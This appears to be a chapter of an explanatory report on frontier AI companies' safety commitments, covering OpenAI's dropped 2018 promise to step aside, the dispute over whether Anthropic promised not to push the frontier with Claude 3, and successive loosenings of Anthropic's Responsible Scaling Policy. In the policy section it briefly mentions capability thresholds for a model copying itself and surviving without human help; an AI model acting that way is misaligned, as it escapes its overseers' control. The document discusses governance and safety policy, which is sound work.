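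The language closest to the 2018 promise in the 2026 principles comes under resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the 2018 promise, this could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a rival shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI took a similar position in November 2026, when it called for shared limits.

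The 2026 statement is a much weaker commitment. In 2018 OpenAI wrote "we commit", described what it would do, and suggested a probability and a time limit for triggering the promise. In 2026 Altman wrote "we expect", without saying who would decide that such a period had begun or what OpenAI would do if the others refused. He was describing a joint pause after which OpenAI would carry on, whereas under the 2018 promise OpenAI would have stopped alone and let somebody else finish first.

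Altman acknowledges that OpenAI's goals can conflict. He says the company might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning it would give users less freedom to protect society from new risks. He gives no example of OpenAI giving up its own place in the race and the money that came with it, as the 2018 promise would have required.

He does give reasons that could be used to defend dropping the clause. He thinks the great danger is that "a small handful of companies" will use and control superintelligence, and that the remedy is to put AI in as many people's hands as possible. In a post on his personal blog from the same month, quoted by Desmarais, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that nobody should have the ring. The clause assumed that one project would reach AGI first and that the others should help it do so safely. Someone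 who thinks no single project should have that position would see helping the leader as a mistake.

Altman also argues that society has to deal with each new level of capability as it arrives, and that OpenAI learned the value of releasing models step by step after worrying too much about GPT-2, an early language model. If AGI comes gradually, there may be no distinct final stage for a race to endanger and no obvious moment for OpenAI to step aside. Some of this is persuasive, but the 2018 worry was that competitors would rush, and they can rush through many small steps as well as one large one. Wide access to finished models does little to stop the companies that build them from cutting back on testing.

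These reasons would be easier to credit if Altman had used them to explain the change. In the same document, he promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but readers had to compare the two texts to discover that the earlier promise was missing. He writes that OpenAI has become "a much larger force in the world", which might explain why it no longer sees itself as assisting someone else, but he doesn't draw that connection.

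### What force the Charter still has

Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a natural reading, though OpenAI hasn't said so. The five new principles leave out the promise, but that doesn't cancel it, and the 2018 Charter, which contains it, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the Charter would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. In a policy agenda dated 3 June, however, OpenAI (2026) stated that its work was guided by the new principles.

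The Charter used to have some legal weight. In August 2018, OpenAI told prospective investors in a term sheet that its duty to its principles and mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to The Verge. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* treats similar wording in the for-profit company's later operating agreement as imposing a legal duty on the people running it, and argues that the most important question about any restructuring was whether that duty would survive.

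In October 2025 OpenAI replaced that company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its owners. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to oppose the change. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) explains that, under the agreement with California, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's entire board. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists further conditions. Senior members of the corporation must report to the attorneys general every quarter on progress towards OpenAI's mission, and members of the nonprofit's board must do so twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers over the corporation. The attorneys general can go to court if a dispute arises.

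These conditions protect the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It is not clear whether they also protect the Charter's more specific principles, or whether the new corporation's documents kept the old wording that gave the Charter precedence over profit. The difference matters because the mission is so broad that OpenAI's directors could defend either stepping aside for Anthropic or beating it as faithful to the mission. They would have much less room to choose if they were legally bound by the 2018 promise.

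The directors still seem free to stop competing. When Delaware's attorney general announced her decision, she said that directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A race that left too little time for testing would plausibly count as such a question, and the directors could then accept the loss to stockholders, as the 2019 structure had also allowed. But a rival that thought it had met the Charter's conditions would still have no evident way to force them to stop competing.

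The spring 2026 trial did not settle any of this. The Charter was in evidence, and The Verge's list of exhibits describes it as covering long-term safety, which is the heading the clause appears under. But Reuters' account of Sutskever's testimony and the courtroom posts by Robertson and colleagues on Toner's and Murati's testimony mention no questions about the clause. The clause could have come up elsewhere in the three weeks of hearings without reporters noticing.

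Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's side, in closing arguments, accused Altman and Brockman of failing to open-source OpenAI's technology or prioritise safety as its "founding charter" required. The phrase probably refers to the nonprofit's 2015 incorporation papers. The 2018 Charter would have been a poor basis for a complaint about secrecy, because in it OpenAI predicted that it would publish less of its research. Musk's suit concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its original charitable purpose, and the court could dismiss his claims without deciding what the promise to step aside required.

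## Anthropic's early intention to stay behind the frontier and the dispute over Claude 3

Dario Amodei had fought to keep OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival, but he and his colleagues put no such clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation when they founded the company. Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its first two years believed it had made a different promise, to build powerful models for safety research but not be the first to release them. At least two of them got this impression from Amodei. Others who knew the company well say they never heard of such a promise. The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as leading the field.

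### What Anthropic people said from 2021 to 2023

People who searched in 2024 found no published promise by Anthropic to stay behind the frontier. When Daniela Amodei announced the company in May 2021, she invited applications from people who wanted to combine safety research with "scaling ML models", meaning training machine-learning models with more data and computing power. Scaling was the main way to make models more capable, so Anthropic was open from the beginning about working on capabilities.

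The fullest published statement is *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023. Anthropic wrote there that it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the faster one it expected. It weighed the danger of speeding up the field against the danger that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It kept most of its capabilities research unpublished and aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", but this aim set no limit on how good a released model could be.

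Amodei also said publicly, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2023, that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models far bigger than other organisations' or stirring up hype about the latest advances. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Later that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible, because it had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023. He said the company did a lot of things "to stay on the frontier" once that acceleration had happened.

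Amodei ruled out leaping far ahead and creating hype. Anthropic could have matched its competitors, or moved slightly past them, without contradicting either interview. Many listeners nevertheless concluded that it meant to remain slightly behind.

The private accounts go further. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked with Amodei about the company's plans in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. About sixteen months later, he described the conversation in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a March 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His impression was that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but "only release access to second-best models". As he understood it, the company would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up, and so stay competitive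 without feeding a race.

Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody has published the date of their conversation or Amodei's exact words. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, says he saw Moskovitz's statement online before it disappeared. Some later writers have attributed Gwern's longer description to Moskovitz, which makes Moskovitz's account look more detailed than it is.

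The remaining accounts are second-hand. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion from early 2023, Arnold wrote that an employee had recently told him roughly that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. Another LessWrong user recalled an employee talking of staying 18 or 24 months behind, but added that the employee later denied having said it. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, reported in 2025 that Nishad Singh had the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that also invested in Anthropic.

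Second-hand reports like these change easily as people repeat them. In an essay, Samin quoted Arnold's paraphrase as an employee's own words, then removed it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

Anthropic seemed to tell investors something different. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a leaked fundraising deck in which the company planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The plan is less aggressive than it sounds, since competitors would also improve during those 18 months. The prediction is harder to reconcile with staying behind the frontier, because Anthropic was asking for money to be one of those companies.

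### The Claude that Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first Claude in 2022, roughly half a year before ChatGPT's release, and kept it for safety research. In *Core views*, Anthropic gave this decision as an example of being careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A public release would have shown every other laboratory what was possible.

Nobody can say how much the 2022 delay hurt Anthropic commercially. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and became the company most people associated with AI chatbots. Claude might not have had the same success even without the delay, since OpenAI was better known and had Microsoft behind it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The 2022 delay may be one of the cases he had in mind.

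The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than anything its staff said, because the company risked money and no outside body had asked it to wait. OpenAI started a race a few months later anyway, and Google hurried to respond. Amodei told Patel that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else.

Anthropic's finances may also have influenced when it released Claude. In *Anthropic*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Core views*, one reader asked what purpose a public Claude served, since it seemed likely only to intensify the race. If the purpose was to pay for safety research, the reader thought Anthropic should say so. Another reader recalled that Claude's first limited release came about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested $300 million. FTX had bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, which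 could expect no more money from FTX. The commercial explanation is compatible with the official one, because after ChatGPT, releasing Claude would do less to speed up the field and holding it back would cost more.

Anthropic's official explanation also suggests that it was not strictly following the rule Gwern described. Anthropic wrote that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between the model and the public state of the art was "smaller", which, read literally, means that Claude was still ahead. Arnold noticed this at the time and wondered whether Anthropic meant that competitors had better models in private. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, after which Claude was clearly not the best public model.

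For the next year, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was choosing to stay behind or failing to catch up. In 2023, Claude could read much longer documents than ChatGPT, up to about 75,000 words at a time, but Gwern noted that Claude 2 was otherwise substantially weaker than GPT-4.

### The launch of Claude 3

Anthropic announced three Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, the most capable of which was Opus. It wrote that Opus beat its peers on most of the usual tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also explained the hypothesis behind its strategy, that a company at the frontier was in the best position to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. Anthropic promised that its safeguards would keep pace, and said it planned frequent updates over the following months because it did not think model intelligence was anywhere near its limits.

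The claim that Opus was the best model depended on which version of GPT-4 it was compared with. Anthropic's table mostly used scores from the original version, released a year earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, Opus scored 86.8% and the original GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, a programming test, Opus scored 84.9%, about 18 points above the original. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called this "a really big deal", because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores in over a year.

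GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had made available in November 2023, scored 2.9 points higher than Opus on HumanEval. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion compiled the published scores and found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on every test with results for both models. The comparison left out one important test, GPQA, because nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score on it. GPQA is a set of science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine, and the same person thought that Opus probably beat every version of GPT-4 on it.

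Independent tests gave similar results. A participant in the discussion ran both models on 267 New York Times Connections puzzles, in which players sort words into groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Another commenter, working on a separate benchmark, found Opus very slightly better. Opus was also more expensive. Willison listed its price at $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

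Anthropic disclosed the problem in an easily missed footnote, where it mentioned that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a review published that week, called Anthropic's new model "the real deal" but described the company's scores as showing a narrow win over GPT-4 Turbo.

### Whether Anthropic had broken a promise

One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that Anthropic had misled people, because either Opus was no better than its peers and the advertising was wrong, or it was better and Anthropic was pushing the frontier after implying that it wouldn't. The critic conceded that, as far as they knew, the company had never explicitly said it wouldn't, and that the belief had spread through word of mouth and some vague remarks by Amodei. But the critic thought Anthropic must have known what people believed and had benefited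 from not correcting them, because engineers who worry about safety would rather work for a company they think isn't racing.

This argument leaves out a middle case, in which a model is slightly better than anything else on sale but doesn't advance the frontier "meaningfully", the word Moskovitz remembered. Several people defended Anthropic on that ground, saying that Opus roughly matched what OpenAI had released a year earlier and that OpenAI surely had something stronger on the way. The commenter who argued this most firmly softened the claim after using Opus for a day. They found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning than its scores suggested, and concluded that it did advance the frontier "at least a little".

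A small advance could still have encouraged a race. One participant expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, and imagined OpenAI's managers telling staff to move faster before too many customers did the same. The belief that Opus was better might be enough to produce that reaction. *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3, a New Trio of Multimodal Models*, an industry newsletter's report on the launch, ended by saying that other teams were now under pressure to build something more advanced. If Anthropic was holding back to avoid provoking its competitors, its advertising mattered as much as its benchmark scores. The advertising was also hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a year earlier about not creating hype, and that statement was public.

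Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that critics had to judge Anthropic by its advertising. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they have to ignore its announcement that it has done the opposite. Another commenter replied that marketing departments often write things that the leadership and most technical staff don't believe. That is true of marketing in general, but this announcement also explained the company's strategy, and Anthropic kept running advertisements that called Claude 3 the smartest model on the market.

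Other people thought Anthropic had an intention that later changed, but had never made a promise. According to one commenter, Anthropic meant until about the middle of 2022 to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward significantly, and gave this up around the end of that year, perhaps because ChatGPT had made the race "hot". This account fits most of the evidence. Anthropic held Claude back before ChatGPT came out and wrote the ambitious fundraising deck afterward. Gwern's conversation in late October 2022 took place just before the change. If Moskovitz's took place at about the same time, Amodei could have described his plans honestly to both men.

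But changing the plan didn't excuse Anthropic from telling people about the change, which it never did, even though some had invested money, taken jobs or supported the company on the basis of the earlier plan. Some defenders pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set no limit based on what competitors had released. The critic who had called the launch misleading replied that the policy could be read either way, because someone who already believed Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier would have taken the policy as an additional limit. Gwern decided that he should have read the policy more carefully, and said he would probably stop sharing research ideas with Anthropic for a while.

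The fundraising deck led to a more serious accusation. One critic argued that Amodei had lied to somebody if he had told investors that he hoped for an unbeatable lead and told Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead. Gwern disagreed, arguing that the deck was about which companies would *train* the best models, and that a company can train a model without selling it. In Gwern's view, Anthropic and one competitor might settle into first and second place, each holding back improvements that it could release if a newcomer became a threat. Another commenter suggested that "anyone" in the deck meant newcomers such as the French company Mistral, not OpenAI.

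The critic doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised even more after advising investors to think of their money as a donation. Gwern's reading is possible, but OpenAI put its unusual terms in writing and had investors sign them. The published parts of Anthropic's deck contain no warning to investors that the company might not sell its best models.

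In a later discussion, a newcomer to the argument was surprised that anyone had believed the promise. The newcomer wrote that very few people could keep such a commitment, and that almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would. One reply was that the promise had looked more realistic in 2021, before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake, just as OpenAI's Charter had looked realistic in 2018. The newcomer's argument is also a weaker defence of Anthropic than it might seem, because if the promise was obviously impossible to keep, Amodei had all the more reason to make sure investors didn't think he was making it.

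Some people thought that Anthropic was right to match its competitors, whatever it had said before. One commenter argued that if several companies had comparable products, investors would spread their money among them, leaving OpenAI with less to spend than if it had a monopoly. Critics doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money, and later evidence favours them. By April 2026 investors valued both companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so competition does not seem to have left OpenAI short of funds, though nobody knows how much it would have raised as a monopoly.

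LessWrong also polled its readers, and most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Habryka warned against taking this as approval. A company can break a promise without doing much harm, but people who rely on its other promises will still want to know.

### What Anthropic answered

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the LessWrong discussion within days of the launch that, when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. As he understood it, the company had a vaguer plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He thought the Responsible Scaling Policy had made the strategy more definite. He later called the affair an honest miscommunication combined with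 a game of telephone.

That may explain how the rumour spread, but not what Moskovitz and Gwern reported, because both had talked to Amodei directly. A better explanation is that Amodei described a general intention and they heard a commitment because they badly wanted AI companies to slow down. Hubinger's experience shows that Anthropic's leaders did not tell everybody the same thing, or at least that not everybody heard it.

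Another Anthropic employee privately told one of the critics that the idea had been widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger replied that he already knew about this and that the critic had described it inaccurately. He thought the employee meant general thoughts about strategy, which people at Anthropic had certainly expressed. If so, staff knew in 2022 that such talk was going around and had more than a year before Claude 3 to tell people how seriously to take it.

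The clearest answer came around the release of the next model in June 2024. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been "noticeably beyond the state of the art" when it came out. This undercuts the defense that Claude 3 did not advance the frontier, since Anthropic apparently thought it did. Whether "noticeably" amounts to "meaningfully" is open to argument, but the words are close in meaning. The exchange is public only through one person's summary, and the June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum still complained that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments. Its author acknowledged that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound, since the company had never made "a hard public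 commitment".

Arnold later told several Anthropic employees at a social gathering that Moskovitz had sincerely believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. By his account, some of them answered that this had never been an explicit commitment, though the company might have been generally trying to do it a couple of years earlier. They agreed that Moskovitz's belief was odd, said they didn't know what had happened, and changed the subject, which Arnold regretted allowing. In 2024, during the debate over a California AI safety bill, he set out his worries in a document for Anthropic's employees, and he later published part of it.

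In that document Arnold listed possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what they heard, or Amodei might have expressed himself badly or changed his mind. Amodei might also have chosen vague words to reassure an important supporter without committing himself, or he might have lied or deceived himself. Arnold thought that even bad communication was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. His advice to employees did not depend on which explanation was right. They had told him that they found Amodei's answers to their hard questions compelling. Arnold wrote that if Amodei could leave intelligent people reassured and mistaken, employees should put less trust in their own sense of reassurance.

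The evidence does not settle which of Arnold's explanations is correct. The two first-hand accounts are very similar, which makes a mishearing less likely, but neither man has published a recording, a letter or a contract. The employees' description of an aim that Anthropic pursued for a while is consistent with almost everything else, including the delay in 2022 and the vague language of *Core views*. By that description, Anthropic did something less serious than breaking a contract, which was to let people with money and talent to offer go on believing that its aim was a promise.

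### Later models and the accusation of untrustworthiness

Anthropic stopped sounding hesitant about leading. It introduced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the world's best coding model, and made a similar claim for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Its settled position appears in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument supports being in front, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had argued that it needed to be close enough to the frontier to study dangerous models.

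On 28 November 2025, Samin published an essay arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. As his first example, he wrote that Amodei had often said in private that he wouldn't push the frontier. According to Samin, the company's leaders had made this promise to prospective employees and philanthropic investors, some of whom now thought Amodei had betrayed them. He argued that if Anthropic had changed its policy because circumstances had changed, it should at least have said so. Samin also accused the company of weakening its safety policy and lobbying against regulation. He kept many of his sources anonymous to protect them, so readers can't check how many people heard the promise or how it was worded.

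Richard Ngo, a researcher who disclosed that he owned shares in OpenAI, objected that the essay was designed to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to find out what had happened. He wrote that people who run AI laboratories sometimes have to change their minds, and that Samin had not asked how much of the inconsistency came from that. Ngo also thought "untrustworthy" was too blunt a word unless Samin said who he was comparing Anthropic with. On the frontier question, Samin had a partial answer to the point about changing minds, since his complaint was that Anthropic had done so without telling the people who were relying on it.

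An employee on Anthropic's alignment team replied that many of Samin's citations put the facts in the worst possible light and that much non-public information pointed the other way. The employee still thought the company was a good place to work on AI safety, and kept a written list of things that would make them resign in protest. An OpenAI employee was glad that a competitor existed, because one company controlling AI worried them more.

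One person who replied separated two questions that most people had treated as one. They thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, and that the world would be worse if its staff had resisted, but also that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Someone with this view could welcome Claude 3 and still put less trust in Anthropic's next promise.

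Another commenter suspected that the quarrel was really about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A company that makes good models, publishes safety research and behaves somewhat better than its competitors is doing useful work if the danger is fairly small. If the danger is large, the company is helping to bring the catastrophe closer, and its better behaviour counts for little. This explains much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic should lead, but not about whether it misled people, since someone who thinks the danger is small can still object to being misled.

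### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei defends leading by appealing to a "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay he says this means that a successful company can use the market to spread good practice, not that it should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of something responsible it does, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in doing the same. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

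Amodei is describing his own company's successes, and his story about recruits doesn't name the practices or the competitors. The mechanism is plausible, though, and other companies did publish safety policies after Anthropic did. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the researchers and customers they attract. A competitor can copy a safety policy without giving up its position, but it would find it much harder to copy a decision like the one in 2022 to leave a finished model unreleased.

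Some critics accept that Anthropic should stay in the race but think it does too little to end it. In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them wrote that the company could call on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, try to agree with other laboratories to slow down, and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. The critic thought Anthropic could do all of this without losing its position. Amodei took up part of this in the autumn of 2026, when he proposed that companies and governments limit the pace of AI together, but he still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

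Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, objects more fundamentally that Anthropic's founders helped to create the race they later said they had to join. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. Ellen cites the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei argued in 2019 for enlarging OpenAI's language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately. Amodei hoped to use the lead to make the models safe. Gwern understood him to have much the same plan for Anthropic three years later, which was to build the strongest model and withhold it.

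The plan did not work well at OpenAI. The company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, apparently sooner than Amodei wanted. By Hao's account, the model led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for the same. OpenAI had also published a paper describing how it built the model. A laboratory that trains ahead of everyone else therefore has to control what it sells and publishes, even when its managers and investors want something different. Amodei had more power over these decisions at Anthropic, which may be why the company held back the first Claude for as long as it did.

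Ellen also disputes the claim that others would soon have built such models anyway. Hao reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. If that account is right, restraint at OpenAI could have delayed such models by some years. The same evidence helps Anthropic's case from 2023 onwards, because Google and Meta were by then spending heavily on large models, and restraint by one company would have slowed progress much less. Ellen's argument is therefore stronger against what the founders did at OpenAI than against the release of Claude 3.

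Amodei now concedes part of his critics' argument. He writes that there is "a real tension" in his strategy, because being ahead accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has handled it imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes. He believes its record justifies the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that a race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead. By his account, then, Anthropic could have kept influencing its competitors from second place, as Moskovitz and Gwern thought it intended to. It chose to have more influence and accepted that AI would advance faster as a result.

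## Promises to pause when safety falls behind, and the clauses that loosen them

When critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word with Claude 3, some defenders pointed to a promise the company had actually published. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or to hold back their release, whenever its safeguards were not ready. This promise stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for almost two and a half years, while Anthropic added exceptions to it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with promises to delay that depend mainly on what competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added conditions about competitors to their own policies.

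### How the first policy worked

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for dealing with catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic borrowed the idea for the framework from biologists, who handle more dangerous germs in more secure laboratories.

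The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-1 covered systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2, because any dangerous information they gave was unreliable or no better than what a search engine would find. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic postponed defining ASL-4, but promised to define the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

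If Anthropic was training a successor to Claude 2 that might reach ASL-3, it had to test the model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also had to test at least every three months, in case people found ways to get more out of a model that had already finished training. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Since that gap was larger than the fourfold increase allowed between tests, the model should not have been able to cross it before the next test.

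If the tests showed that the model could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to secure the weights so well that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and a government could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, it also needed protections against misuse strong enough that expert testers could not get catastrophic help from the model. Anthropic had to stop training if the security was late, but if only the protections against misuse were late, it could finish training and delay the release.

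Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic would pause "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood the policy the same way. The institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes her as saying that if Anthropic believed its tools' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

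Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, but it did report some of its own failures. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic relied on the margin to stop in time, and it now said its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

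### The exceptions of 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met these conditions.

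Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) kept the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would be adding only a little to a danger that already existed. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

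This exception was much easier to use than the one for emergencies. A catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, the other developer could be a well-meaning company, and Anthropic could act without first consulting a government. Version 2 also loosened the basic rules by giving Anthropic six months between tests instead of three. A model with an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer move up to ASL-3, and would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold before it understood the threats well, and no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards.

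Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which followed on 31 March, was stricter in one respect: it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, so it could now build an ASL-3 model before deciding what to test for at ASL-4. It said that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

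The edit that drew the most suspicion came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that the standard no longer covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights. He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access.

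Anthropic argued that a terrorist would be more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right about biological weapons. But a company that falls short of a security standard just before a launch can either improve its security or rewrite the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fallen short.

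In other respects the release of Opus 4 is the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them before the launch. Other companies were less careful that spring. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), though critical of the company, noted that it had mostly avoided scandal while Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model. The article also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

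### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that, under the old policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

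Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, which broke the news, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats his remarks.

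Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It said that testing had not clearly shown whether many models were safe or dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that companies might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures, meant to keep out the best-equipped state hackers, without government help.

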